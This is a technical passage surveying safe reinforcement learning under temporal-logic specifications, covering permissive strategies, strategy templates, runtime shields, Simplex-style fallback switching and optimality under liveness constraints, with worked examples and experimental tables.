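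Suppose an engineer lists, for every history, the actions that a correct controller may take next, without excluding any correct controller. For every $n$, the list must allow "stay" after $n$ steps at $s_0$, because a controller that stays once more and then moves is correct. A controller that always stays therefore obeys the list but never reaches $s_1$. More memory doesn't help, since the argument already covers lists that depend on the whole history. So this game has no maximally permissive strategy.

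There is an endless series of permissive strategies: "move at once", "stay at most once, then move", "stay at most twice, then move", and so on. Each allows everything the previous one allows, plus one more stay, so none is the most permissive. The only list of allowed actions that covers the whole series also allows staying forever.

Every finite game with a correct strategy has at least one permissive strategy. Such a game has only finitely many correct memoryless strategies, so if there are any, a controller can pick one at the start and store its choice. In the two-state game, this construction gives "move at once", the only correct memoryless strategy. It earns the least of all correct strategies, because each extra step at $s_0$ earns more. Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimal strategy would need infinite memory. Under discounting, no correct strategy for this game is optimal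 even with infinite memory, because each one leaves $s_0$ at some definite step and leaving one step later earns more.

A list of allowed actions is a safety rule, because a run breaks it as soon as the controller takes an action not on the list. Such a list can therefore capture a specification exactly only if the specification amounts to a safety rule in the model at hand.

### Which specifications amount to safety rules

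Some formulas that look like liveness do amount to safety rules once the environment's moves come into play. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, use a coffee machine with two requirements:

- After a press of the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at its next step or eventually brew.
- After a press of the emergency button, it must stop brewing immediately and for good.

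The first requirement sets no deadline for brewing, so the conjunction is not a safety formula. However, if a machine delays its answer and the user presses the emergency button in the meantime, the machine is still required to brew a coffee but no longer allowed to. Every correct machine therefore answers each request at its next step, which is a safety rule.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner call such properties *reactive safety* properties. The definition is about whole controllers instead of single runs. A property qualifies if every controller that violates it has some finite exchange of inputs and outputs after which any controller that has behaved the same way so far must also violate it. They prove that these are exactly the properties for which one can test a controller by checking each of its runs against some ordinary safety rule. Wen and colleagues report that these are also exactly the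 properties for which maximally permissive strategies exist.

The test for reactive safety works on a deterministic parity automaton for the formula:

1. Delete every automaton state from which no controller can satisfy the formula against all inputs.
2. Search what is left for a reachable cycle on which the parity condition fails.

If there is no such cycle, the property is a reactive safety property, and the remaining automaton is the equivalent safety rule. For the coffee machine, the first step deletes the state "coffee owed, emergency button pressed". The machine can then no longer reach the state where it waits with a coffee owed, which contained the only bad cycle. In the two-state game, the first step deletes nothing, and the loop at $s_0$ is a bad cycle. The "work" loop at the bench is also a bad cycle.

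Solving the problem for an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but most of that time goes into building the automaton, which synthesis needs anyway. It makes sense to run the test first, because a designer whose specification passes can use the methods for safety rules without losing any correct controller.

### Forcing the visit with a counter

If the specification fails the test, the simplest remedy is to replace it with a stricter one. For example, "visit C infinitely often" becomes "never let more than $k$ steps pass without a visit to C". Like any deadline, this is a safety rule, and a counter in the state can enforce it. Every controller that obeys the rule also satisfies the original specification. However, the rule excludes correct controllers that sometimes take longer.

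Wen and colleagues measured this effect on their collision-avoidance game. They kept the 3-by-3 grid, the reward for diagonal positions and the discount factor of 0.9, but also required the controlled robot to visit one of two opposite corners infinitely often. They first computed a memoryless permissive strategy for this specification. They then built six games with a counter of the robot's moves since its last corner visit, each with a higher limit than the one before, and computed the maximally permissive strategy for each.

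| Permissive strategy | Highest learned value | Learning time (seconds) | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| memoryless | 5.7368 | 9.87 | 200,000 |
| limit 4 | 8.0922 | 9.70 | 190,000 |
| limit 6 | 8.8658 | 16.00 | 330,000 |
| limit 8 | 9.2442 | 27.34 | 550,000 |
| limit 10 | 9.4647 | 41.54 | 830,000 |
| limit 14 | 9.7034 | 83.88 | 1,720,000 |
| limit 20 | 9.8616 | 275.88 | 5,340,000 |

The values follow a simple pattern. Without the corner requirement the best possible value is 10. With limit $k$, the learned value falls short of 10 by

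$$0.9^{k} + 0.9^{2k} + 0.9^{3k} + \dots = \frac{0.9^k}{1-0.9^k},$$

and the match is exact to all four decimals in all six rows. This is the discounted worth of one missed reward in every $k$ moves, so the learner seems to have found strategies that give up a single reward per detour. The memoryless strategy fits the same formula with $k = 2$, as if the robot missed every second reward.

The formula also shows that returns diminish as the limit rises. Raising it from 4 to 20 recovers 1.77, while raising it from 20 to 30 would add less than 0.1. Learning with limit 20 took 28 times as many iterations as with limit 4, although a counter with five times the range makes the model only about five times larger.

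Discounting makes the remaining loss look small. With a limit of 20, the loss is 1.4% of the best value, because the first missed reward comes late and is heavily discounted. Under mean payoff, missing one reward in 20 moves would be a 5% loss.

Wen and colleagues also tested a conditional specification on a 4-by-4 grid. The controlled robot had to visit two corners infinitely often if the other robot kept visiting the other two. The learned values were lower than those for collision avoidance alone because the permissive strategy, which had no adjustable counters, excluded longer delays before visiting the corners. The specification itself allowed the robot to follow the best collision-avoiding strategy for any finite number of moves before turning to the corners.

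### When a counter loses too much

At the bench, no controller can guarantee a visit to C within $k$ steps, because the door may be shut at every check. Given that deadline, the safety algorithm would delete every state and report that the task is impossible. The counter has to limit something the robot controls, such as the number of work steps between checks. The robot can follow the safety rule "at most K work steps, then check", and doing so satisfies the original specification with probability one.

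The loss of reward is harder to avoid. Křetínský and colleagues object that reducing a parity condition to a safety rule, as Bernet and colleagues did, can leave the learner arbitrarily far from the value it could have reached. They don't spell out an example, but suppose a robot in a corridor earns 1 for each step it spends at one end and has to keep visiting the other end, $d$ steps away. If the safety rule allows at most $k$ steps between visits, the robot spends at least $2d$ of every $k$ steps walking, so its mean payoff is at most $1 - 2d/k$. It earns nothing if $k = 2d$, but its mean payoff can get arbitrarily close to 1 as $k$ increases.

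For any limit the designer fixes in advance, a long enough corridor makes it a bad choice. On Wen and colleagues' grid, the required corners were never far away, so modest limits were enough. A designer who doesn't know the reward cannot tell whether a modest limit will be enough, because the right limit depends on where the rewards are. Křetínský and colleagues conclude that for parity specifications, learning cannot simply follow synthesis as a separate second phase.

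### Measuring how much a strategy allows

Inclusion doesn't rank every pair of permissive strategies. If a robot can linger in two places, one strategy may allow ten steps at the first and none at the second, while another may allow the reverse, so neither includes the other. Bouyer and colleagues replace inclusion with a number. Each of the controller's moves has a weight, and a strategy incurs that weight as a penalty whenever it blocks the move. A run's penalty is the long-run average per step, or infinity if the run violates the specification. A strategy's penalty is that of its worst run, and the most permissive strategy is the one with the lowest penalty.

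By this measure a most permissive strategy always exists. Bouyer and colleagues find one by turning each set of moves the controller might allow into a single move of a new game, with a penalty (a negative reward) for the moves it leaves out. The problem is then to maximise mean payoff under a parity condition. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the number of priorities (the numbers in the parity condition) and polynomial in the size of the game and the largest penalty.

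In one of the paper's examples, the controller has to block a loop now and then, at a penalty of 2, to force another visit to a required state. Blocking it once every $k$ moves gives an average penalty of about $2/k$ per step. If $k$ grows with each visit, the average approaches 0, the best possible value, but the strategy needs infinite memory.

The measure gives a principled way to choose a strategy for learning when the candidates cannot be compared by inclusion, but it has two drawbacks. A learner that needs a finite model cannot use an infinite-memory strategy, so in practice the designer still has to stop at some $k$. The designer also has to set the weights by guessing which moves will turn out to be valuable. A strategy with a low penalty can still block the one move that earns the reward, unless the designer knew to give that move a high weight.

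### Templates: rules about the long run

Another approach is to state directly what the controller must do in the long run, instead of listing allowed actions. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) describes a large set of correct strategies with a *strategy template*, which consists of three kinds of conditions on single moves, or *edges* of the game graph. Any strategy that follows the template is correct from every state in the winning region.

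In the paper's running example, the controller at state $a$ can stay there or move to $b$, $c$ or $d$, and at $d$ it can move to $a$, $b$ or $e$. The adversary moves at $b$.

**Unsafe edges** are moves that the controller must never make. If the specification forbids state $f$, then $d \to e$ is unsafe, because from $e$ the controller can no longer prevent a visit to $f$. The list of unsafe edges is the same one used in safety games.

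**Live groups** express progress. A live group is a set of edges with the condition that if the run visits their starting states infinitely often, it must also use edges from the group infinitely often:

$$\Box\Diamond\, \mathit{source}(H) \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\Diamond\, H.$$

If the specification is to visit $c$ or $d$ infinitely often, the group is $\{a \to c,\; a \to d\}$. Staying at $a$ makes no progress, and after a move to $b$ the adversary can send the run straight back. The controller may still stay at $a$ or move to $b$ any number of times, provided that it always goes to $c$ or $d$ again later.

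**Co-live edges** are moves that the controller may make only finitely often. If the specification is to visit $b$ only finitely often, the edges $a \to b$, $d \to b$ and $d \to e$ are co-live. The edge $d \to e$ is included because every path from $e$ leads to $b$. Live groups cannot express this requirement, because a strategy that alternates forever between $c$ and $b$ keeps making good moves but still visits $b$ infinitely often.

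The algorithm for live groups works outwards from the required states. It first collects the moves that let the controller bring the run to these states, then the moves that lead to the states found so far, and so on, with one group for each layer. A run that keeps visiting an outer layer must keep moving to the next layer in, so by induction it keeps reaching the required states.

In a game with $n$ states and $m$ edges, finding the unsafe edges for a safety specification takes time proportional to $m$. For specifications of the form "visit infinitely often" or "visit only finitely often", the computation takes time proportional to $nm$. For a parity condition with highest number $d$, the bound is $n^{d + O(1)}$. These worst-case times match those of standard algorithms for finding a single correct strategy, so finding the larger set of strategies takes no longer by this measure.

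An ordinary controller is easy to recover from a template by dropping the unsafe and co-live edges and taking the remaining ones in turn at each state. This works because the algorithms leave at least one usable edge at every state in the winning region, and at least one from each live group wherever that group applies.

For the robot at the bench, the template is the single live group {check}. It allows "K work steps, then one check" for every K, and it also allows a robot whose working spells grow without limit. The earlier argument against lists does not apply, because a template constrains the whole run and a controller that only ever works violates it.

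Templates still exclude some correct strategies. For the states $a$, $b$ and $d$ from the example and the specification "visit $d$ infinitely often", the algorithm returns the live group $\{a \to d\}$. A correct controller could instead go from $a$ to $b$, where the adversary chooses between $a$ and $d$, and move from $a$ to $d$ only when the adversary has just sent it back to $a$. If the adversary always chooses $d$, the run is $a, b, d, a, b, d, \dots$, which violates the template because it never uses the edge $a \to d$.

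*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends templates to games in which both players move at the same time, and these templates also exclude some correct strategies. A live group in these games requires the probabilities of making progress to add up to infinity over the run, but in one example a strategy reaches its target with probability one although the sum is finite. An older, more complicated template by Baier and colleagues covers every correct strategy. According to Anand and colleagues, it takes longer to compute and loses many solutions when engineers combine several specifications.

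Anand and colleagues designed their templates for two uses, one of which was combining specifications. They solve each specification separately and join the conditions. If the joined template leaves no usable edge at some state, for example because the only edge in a live group is also co-live, the algorithm adds the requirement that the run eventually stop visiting that state and computes the templates again. This method can miss a solution that exists, but on 1,400 test games adapted from the field's synthesis competition, their tool returned the full winning region every time. When specifications arrived one by one, the tool was much faster than the leading solver, which had to start again each time.

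The other use is coping with faults. If the move $a \to d$ becomes unavailable, the controller can switch to $a \to c$ without solving the game again.

### Correcting a trained policy at run time

A template specifies what must happen eventually, but a robot has to choose an action now. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) turns templates into shields that make this choice for both safety and liveness specifications. The shield takes a policy already trained for reward alone and adjusts the action probabilities at each step, without changing the policy itself. Building the shield requires the graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy. The method can treat random transitions as adversarial, to obtain sure satisfaction, or as random, to obtain almost-sure satisfaction.

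The shield keeps a counter $n_a$ of how often the run has used each co-live action $a$. For each live group $H$ it keeps a counter $n_H$ of visits to the group's starting states since the last use of an action from the group. If the policy assigns probability $\mu(a)$ to an action, the shield changes it to

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe,} \\ \mu(a) - \eta\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live,} \\ \mu(a) + \eta\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to live group } H, \end{cases}$$

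and leaves other actions as they are. It then replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest to sum to one. Any action whose probability is now at or below a small threshold $\theta$ drops to 0, and the shield rescales once more. The enforcement parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the pressure builds.

Suppose a trained policy at the bench works with probability 0.98 and checks with probability 0.02. The shield changes the probability of a check as follows:

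| Steps at W since the last check | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 11% | 51% |
| 100 | 51% | 91% |

With $\theta = 0.05$, the probability of working drops to 0 after 186 steps without a check if $\eta = 0.1$, or after 1,860 steps if $\eta = 0.01$, and the robot must then check.

The proof of correctness follows the same lines. Unsafe actions have probability 0. A co-live action loses $\eta$ with each use, so its probability reaches 0 after at most about $1/\eta$ uses. If the run keeps visiting the starting states of a live group without using the group, the probabilities of the other actions shrink until they fall below $\theta$, and only actions from the group remain. In a template with live groups alone, this happens after at most about $(1/\theta - 1)/\eta$ visits. With fixed settings, the shield is therefore a bounded counter on attempts, but it shifts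 the probabilities gradually, and an operator can change $\eta$ while the robot runs, for instance to send it to the charger urgently when the battery is low.

#### How much reward the correction costs

For discounted reward, Anand and colleagues prove that small enough values of $\eta$ and $\theta$ bring the loss below any chosen amount if every state lies in the winning region. Only the early part of a run matters much under discounting, and a gentle shield hardly changes that part. They point out that an even simpler method here is to start with a very small $\eta$ and raise it later, when the rewards no longer count for much.

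Mean payoff requires stronger assumptions about the model. For "visit infinitely often" specifications, the loss can again be made as small as desired if every state can also reach every other. For general parity conditions, the controller must also be able to reach a state with a better even number from every state with an odd one. The bench meets these conditions, but a building with two wings and one-way doors would not. The shield doesn't take the reward into account, so it might lead the robot into the wing where it earns less, although the robot would still satisfy the specification there.

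Under the conditions for mean payoff, a policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the specification almost surely, even without a shield. The policy at the bench, with its 2% of checks, is an example. In such a model, the shield adds control over how often the required visits happen. If the designer wants sure satisfaction and the model permits it, the shield also guarantees that every possible run satisfies the specification.

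#### Experiments

The main experiments test this control over frequency. Anand and colleagues generated 383 grid worlds with random walls and sides of 5 to 13 cells. The rewards lay far from the region the robot had to keep visiting in 189 of them and close to it in 194. For each grid, they trained a policy for average reward alone, then ran it for 100,000 steps in two versions, one with the shield and one with a naive correction that perturbs the policy so that the robot sometimes tries every action.

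At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the required region much more often than the naive one. The naive robot wandered until it reached the region by chance, and no amount of perturbation raised its visits above a very low level. The shielded robot could reach very high visit frequencies by giving up reward. Raising $\eta$ always increased visits and reduced reward, and each added visit reduced reward more when the two regions were far apart, as the corridor example would suggest.

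The naive correction is a weak baseline, but Anand and colleagues could not compare their method with the two closest existing shields because those tools were not accessible. They also applied the shield to LunarLander, a standard reinforcement learning task. The trained policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad. The shield enforced landings on the pad, using a coarse grid in place of the continuous state. They published recordings of this test but no success rates.

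## Handing control back to the initial controller

The shield of Anand and colleagues corrects the learner at every step. A simpler method lets the learner act freely for a while and then returns control to the initial controller until that controller has made some progress on the specification. It needs no strategy template, because the initial controller already satisfies the specification by itself.

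Engineers used this idea in the *Simplex architecture* before they applied it to learning. The architecture began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while the system runs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a simple controller for dangerous situations, a high-performance controller without guarantees, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in control. In the learning version, the initial controller is the simple one and the learner is the high-performance one.

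### Safety: the initial controller must be able to recover

For a safety specification, a state is *recoverable* if the initial controller, started there, keeps the system safe forever. The monitor lets the learner take an action only if every state the action could lead to is recoverable. Otherwise, the initial controller acts.

The system then stays safe by induction, starting from a recoverable state. If the learner acts, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. If the initial controller acts, the next state is recoverable because it lies on a run that the initial controller keeps safe forever. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses actions, so the learner can be an untrained neural network. The learner regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) notes that the traditional Simplex approach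 had no established guidelines for returning control to the learner.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves the result for systems with known, deterministic dynamics and performs the check by simulation. At each step, the monitor simulates the learner's proposed action, followed by up to N steps of the initial controller (Bastani's "backup policy"). It accepts the proposal if the simulated run reaches, without a violation, a state already known to be safe forever, such as a walking robot standing still. If the run doesn't reach such a state within N steps, the monitor rejects the proposal, which may lose reward but is always safe. Simulating one run takes much less computation than verifying every state in advance, which can take time exponential in the number of state variables. If the dynamics are random, the check has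 to cover every possible outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a similar switch for continuous systems with estimated dynamics.

Which states are recoverable depends on the initial controller, so the monitor can block actions that a maximally permissive strategy would allow. On the icy floor, the largest safe region was an arch of nine cells. Suppose the initial controller moves left whenever it can, and otherwise goes up and down the left column. From the three lower cells of the right column, it would walk onto the ice or into the hole, so only the other six cells are recoverable. The goal is not one of them, so the learner can never reach it. Another initial controller might return to the left column along the arch, which would make all nine cells recoverable, even though the two controllers behave identically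 from the start cell.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, found the same kind of over-caution in comparing three monitors in a simulated hallway. A robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway, and faster than the robot, repeatedly came through. The backup policy drove the robot into a side pocket. Two of the monitors considered only an immediate or almost immediate switch to the backup policy. They sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, and it never reached the goal.

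The third monitor, *gatekeeper*, searched the next ten seconds for any moment when the robot could safely switch to the backup policy. The robot hid from the obstacle once and then drove to the goal. Gatekeeper relaxes the invariant so that the next state need not be recoverable if the learner's predicted path leads safely to a recoverable state later. This makes the monitor less cautious, but it must predict the learner's behaviour further ahead.

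The two cautious monitors kept the robot safe but didn't get it to the goal, so recoverability alone doesn't ensure progress. At the bench, working is never dangerous, so a monitor that intervenes only to prevent danger would let the learner work forever.

### Liveness: infinitely many turns for the initial controller

For "visit C infinitely often", the initial controller therefore needs regular turns, even when there is no danger. Suppose it gets infinitely many turns and, whatever happened before, the system reaches C during each one with probability at least $z > 0$. Then the system visits C infinitely often with probability one.

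To see why, start from any turn. It misses C with probability at most $1-z$. Given that it missed, the next turn also misses with probability at most $1-z$, and so on. The probability that $k$ turns in a row all miss is therefore at most

$$(1-z)^k,$$

which tends to zero as $k$ grows. So for each turn, the probability that C is never visited from then on is zero. If the system visited C only finitely often, there would be some turn from which all turns miss. There are only countably many turns to consider, each with probability zero, so the total probability is also zero.

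The turns need not be independent. The learner may even use everything it has observed to leave the system in the worst possible state for the initial controller, as long as the bound $z$ also holds from that state.

If the synthesised strategy runs for $n$ steps per turn in a finite MDP with $n$ states and smallest nonzero transition probability $p$, then $z \ge p^n$ from any state in the winning region. With 5 states and $p = 0.2$, $z \ge 0.2^5 = 0.00032$. At this lower bound, a 99% chance of at least one visit in $k$ turns requires $(1-0.00032)^k \le 0.01$, so about 14,400 turns may be needed.

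The actual chance is often much higher than the bound. An example for comparison is a chain of five states ending in C, where each step forward succeeds with probability 0.2 and a failure sends the robot back to the first state.

| Model and turn | Chance of reaching C in one turn | Turns for a 99% chance of one visit |
|---|---|---|
| general bound, 5 states, $p = 0.2$ | at least 0.00032 | at most about 14,400 |
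| staircase, five steps from the bottom | 0.00288 | about 1,600 |
| bench, one check from W | 0.5 | 7 |

Even an exact value of $z$ gives no deadline, because it limits the number of turns but not the time between them. The specification still holds with probability one if the learner's turns last a million steps each, or if each turn is longer than the last.

Long turns for the learner also make the method worthwhile. If the learner acts for $K$ steps at a time and the initial controller for $m$, the initial controller acts in only a fraction $m/(K+m)$ of the steps. "K work steps, then one check" is a schedule of this kind with $m = 1$. Křetínský and colleagues use a similar schedule, but also use some of the turns to explore.

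The same schedule can preserve sure satisfaction when the initial controller reaches $C$ within $n$ steps on every possible run. Then $z = 1$, and every turn of $n$ steps includes a visit to $C$.

### Where the argument fails

The bound $z$ must hold in every state where the learner may leave the system, but it fails outside the winning region. If the learner at the bench takes the shortcut once per turn, with a 1% risk of falling into the pit each time, the probability that the robot has fallen in is 63% after 100 turns and 99.3% after 500. The initial controller has zero probability of reaching C from the pit, so further turns don't help.

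Křetínský and colleagues avoid this by removing the losing states before learning starts. This is in effect the safety invariant applied to the whole specification instead of only to safety.

The initial controller must be correct from every state in which the learner might stop, so a proof that covers only its starting state is not enough. If the controller has memory, that memory must also be kept up to date while the learner acts. Otherwise, a controller that remembers which office to visit next might resume with an outdated record.

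#### Specifications that require something to stop

The specification $\Diamond\Box\,\mathit{docked}$, "eventually, always docked", requires a robot to return to its dock at some point and never leave again. Suppose the initial controller always drives the robot to the dock and keeps it there, but the learner drives it out during each of its turns. If the learner gets infinitely many turns, the robot leaves the dock infinitely often and the run violates the specification. Visits to C don't have this problem, because they count whatever the robot does afterwards.

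The learner must therefore eventually stop leaving the dock. It can either get only finitely many turns or lose access to the harmful moves after some point, as the co-live edges of a strategy template require.

The problem also affects parity conditions. Suppose that states are numbered 0, 1 or 2, and that the initial controller satisfies the condition by staying among the 2s. If the learner visits a 1 in each of its turns, the smallest number seen infinitely often is 1, and the run violates the specification. The learner should then alternate with a controller that heads for a 0 instead of the initial one. If the smallest number in an end component is even, it is enough for that controller to have a fixed positive chance of reaching that number in each of its turns, whatever the learner does inside the component in between.

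If the smallest number is odd, no such repair exists. Křetínský and colleagues give an example with two groups of states in which a controller could correctly stay forever, separated by a state with the number 1. To find out which group gives more reward, a learner has to cross that state, but it may do so only finitely often. It must eventually commit to one group, with some risk that the other is better.

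#### Turns that are too short

Suppose C is five steps along a corridor from the starting point, and the initial controller controls the robot for three steps per turn. If the learner moves the robot back to the starting point after each turn, the robot never reaches C. In a model with $n$ states, turns of $n$ steps are long enough.

No fixed length is enough if the learner can take the robot further away every time, as it might on an unbounded floor. The chance of success can then shrink from turn to turn. If the successive chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that every turn misses is

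$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12,$$

although the initial controller gets infinitely many turns and has some chance in each.

A simple remedy is to let the initial controller keep control until it reaches C, which it does with probability one from anywhere in its winning region. At the bench, the robot then keeps checking until the door opens. For the same K, its mean payoff is lower than with a single check per turn, but it visits C more often. The trade-off between payoff and visit frequency is the same under both rules. If $L$ is the average number of steps between visits, the mean payoff is $1 - 3/L$, because each visit takes an average of two checks and one return.

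### The policy wrapper of Bolychev and colleagues

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya et al., 2025) uses switching for tasks in which a system must approach a goal region and stay near it, such as swinging a pendulum up and balancing it. The only requirement on the initial controller, which the paper calls the *fallback policy*, is that from every starting state, the system's distance to the goal region tends to zero with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The fallback policy can be a standard hand-designed controller and need not earn much reward.

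The learner is a *base policy* already trained by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It comes with a *critic*, an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the discounted reward that the base policy will collect from state $s$. The wrapper combines the base policy with the initial controller without further training or a model of the system.

It stores a benchmark $v^\dagger$, which starts at the critic's value for the first state. At each step $t$, it applies this rule:

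1. If $\hat v(s) \ge v^\dagger + \nu$, where $\nu > 0$ is a fixed threshold, the base policy acts and the benchmark rises to $\hat v(s)$.
2. Otherwise, the base policy acts with probability $\rho_t$ and the fallback policy with probability $1-\rho_t$.

The first case treats a clear rise in the critic's value as a sign that the run is going well. The second gives the base policy some extra chances, which must become rare enough that the $\rho_t$ have a finite sum. In the experiments, $\rho_t = p_{\text{relax}}\lambda^t$, where $p_{\text{relax}}$ is the initial trust in the base policy and $\lambda < 1$ determines how fast this trust fades.

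#### Why the system still approaches the goal

The proof counts the base policy's actions. Each action under the first case raises the benchmark by at least $\nu$, so if the critic never exceeds some value $\bar v$, there are at most $(\bar v - \hat v(s_0))/\nu$ such actions. The expected number of random acceptances is at most the sum of the $\rho_t$, so with probability one there are only finitely many. After the base policy's last action, the fallback policy acts alone and brings the system to the goal. Unlike the schedule for "visit C infinitely often", this rule lets the base policy act only finitely many times, which suits a goal that the system must not keep leaving.

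Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) give a fuller proof in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, the current version of the paper. Nobody can tell at the time which base-policy action is the last, so they fix a step $k$ and consider the runs in which only the fallback policy acts from $k$ onwards. The probability that such a run occurs and still fails to approach the goal is at most $\varepsilon$ for every $k$. As $k$ grows, these runs come to include all runs except a set of probability zero, so the overall probability of failure is also at most $\varepsilon$.

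They also cap the critic's output, because a neural network's estimates need not have an upper limit. When a task's rewards are never positive, the cap is 0.

This proof doesn't require an accurate critic. Poor estimates can reduce the reward, but they cannot give the base policy infinitely many actions. Malaniya and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the critic, with a standard deviation of up to 200 times the threshold $\nu$. With random acceptances turned off and well-trained base policies, the system reached the goal in every trial. The reward fell markedly in only two of the four tasks, and only at the highest noise level.

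The 2025 version has a second theorem about how far the system can stray from the goal and how long it takes to settle. Its proof has a gap when $\varepsilon > 0$. It applies a bound for one uninterrupted run of the fallback policy to a run with several interruptions, although the fallback policy might fail after each interruption. The 2026 bounds use a different assumption about the fallback policy and weaken as the expected number of base-policy actions rises.

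#### The claim about performance

Neither theorem gives a bound on reward, although Bolychev and colleagues write in their abstract that their analysis proves the wrapper preserves or improves the base policy's performance. For mean payoff, the first theorem's proof even suggests otherwise, because the fallback policy eventually acts alone and the long-run average reward is then whatever that policy earns from that point on. At the bench, a wrapper of this kind would let the robot work finitely many times and then check forever, for a mean payoff of 0.

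Under discounting, the wrapper can stay close to the base policy by keeping $\rho_t$ near 1 in the early steps, so that the fallback policy takes over late.

The 2025 experiments by Bolychev and colleagues show this trade-off in two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart that swings up and balances a pole, with 30 trials per setting. Without random acceptances, the system reached the goal in every trial and earned more than the fallback policy alone. With $p_{\text{relax}} = 0.95$, the reward stayed close to the base policy's, but some trials with early or half-trained base policies missed the goal. Because $\lambda$ was 0.9999, $\rho_t$ fell only from 0.95 to 0.86 over 1,000 steps, the length of the longer trials. The base policy was still choosing most actions when the trials ended, whereas the theorem concerns what happens after its last action.

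Malaniya and colleagues dropped the claim from their abstract and ran larger experiments on four simulated tasks, with six settings of $\rho_t$ and 100 trials per combination. They used base policies from three stages of training. For each stage, the table gives the number of combinations, out of 24, in which the wrapper's return (total reward per trial) was significantly higher, not significantly different, or significantly lower.

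| Base policy | Compared with the fallback policy | Compared with the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 1 higher, 8 no difference, 15 lower | 22 higher, 2 no difference, 0 lower |
| intermediate | 11 higher, 4 no difference, 9 lower | 14 higher, 7 no difference, 3 lower |
| strong | 23 higher, 1 no difference, 0 lower | 11 higher, 12 no difference, 1 lower |

For someone who already has a correct controller, the comparison with the fallback policy matters most. The wrapper usually does better than the fallback policy when the base policy is strong and usually does worse when the base policy is weak. In an underwater navigation task, the fallback policy alone averaged a return of −660. With a weak base policy and no random acceptances, the wrapper averaged −1,148, even though the fallback policy chose 89% of the actions.

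A policy can also earn a higher return yet fail to reach the goal in time. In another task, a robot could collect a moving treasure before going to its goal. Under one setting, a strong base policy controlled about 70% of the steps. The average return was 34, compared with −30 for the fallback policy, but only 6% of the trials ended in the goal region. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets no deadline. Under the two settings that relied least on the base policy, every trial ended in the goal region, in all four tasks and at all three stages of training.

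The wrapper does not prevent safety violations, so the base policy may take the system through a forbidden state on its way to the goal. Malaniya and colleagues leave this problem to future work. If the fallback policy safely reaches the goal from every recoverable state, the counting argument would still hold after adding the recoverability check, because the check can only reduce the number of base-policy actions. However, the check would require a model of the system.

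## What "optimal" means under a hard specification

Some memoryless controller is the best of all the correct ones when the specification is a safety property, but a liveness specification may have no best correct controller, even if the engineer knows every probability and reward in the model.

The *supremum* of the correct controllers' values is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. A controller *attains* the supremum if its value equals that number. When rewards are bounded, the supremum always exists, but there may be no correct controller that attains it.

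### The bench under three measures

At the bench, no controller can have a mean payoff above 1. "K work steps, then one check" earns K/(K + 1.5), so a designer who wants at least 0.99 can choose K = 149. But no correct controller with finite memory earns exactly 1. Such a controller turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain in which the robot spends a positive share of its steps at C, where it earns nothing.

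A controller with infinite memory can achieve a long-run average reward of 1 per step, for example by working $n$ steps before its $n$th check. After $n$ checks, it has earned $n(n+1)/2$ and used an average of $1.5n$ steps on checks and returns. Its average reward per step is about 0.971 after 100 checks and 0.997 after 1,000, and approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

Under discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that always works earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Every correct controller earns less than 10, because it has to check at some point and that step earns 0 instead of 1. No correct controller is optimal, even with infinite memory, because delaying the check by one more work step changes a value of $V$ into $1 + 0.9V$, which is higher whenever $V$ is below 10. Delay always earns more in Wen and colleagues' two-state game too. Controllers with finite memory can still get arbitrarily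 close to 10. For example, "K work steps, then one check" earns 9.28 for K = 10 and 9.99 for K = 50.

A third measure is the average number of steps between visits to C. Delay worsens this score, so "always check" attains the optimum of 3.

### Minimising the cost between visits

Ding and colleagues use this kind of measure for tasks that a robot has to repeat forever, such as collecting and delivering items. Their specifications have the form $\Box\Diamond\,\pi \wedge \psi$, where $\pi$ marks the event to repeat and $\psi$ is any LTL formula. Each visit to a $\pi$-state completes a *cycle*. If the action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ costs $g(s_k,a_k) > 0$, the average cost per cycle is

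$$\limsup_{N\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{N} g(s_k,a_k)}{C_N}\right],$$

where $C_N$ is one more than the number of cycles completed by step $N$. They assume that at least one policy satisfies the specification almost surely, which the computation of the winning region can confirm.

Minimising the average cost per step would not serve the same purpose, because a policy that does so may have an infinite cost per cycle. For example, the robot with ever longer working periods has the best possible mean payoff, but its average time between visits to C grows without limit.

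To recognise an optimal policy, Ding and colleagues give a condition that a computer can check one state at a time. Let $\lambda$ be the policy's average cost per cycle, and let $h(s)$ measure how much more it costs to start from $s$ than from some reference state. The policy is optimal if, in every state,

$$h(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\, g(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - \lambda \cdot \Pr(\text{the next state completes a cycle})\Big].$$

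This is a rearranged form of their equation. It charges for each action and gives a credit of $\lambda$ for each completed cycle.

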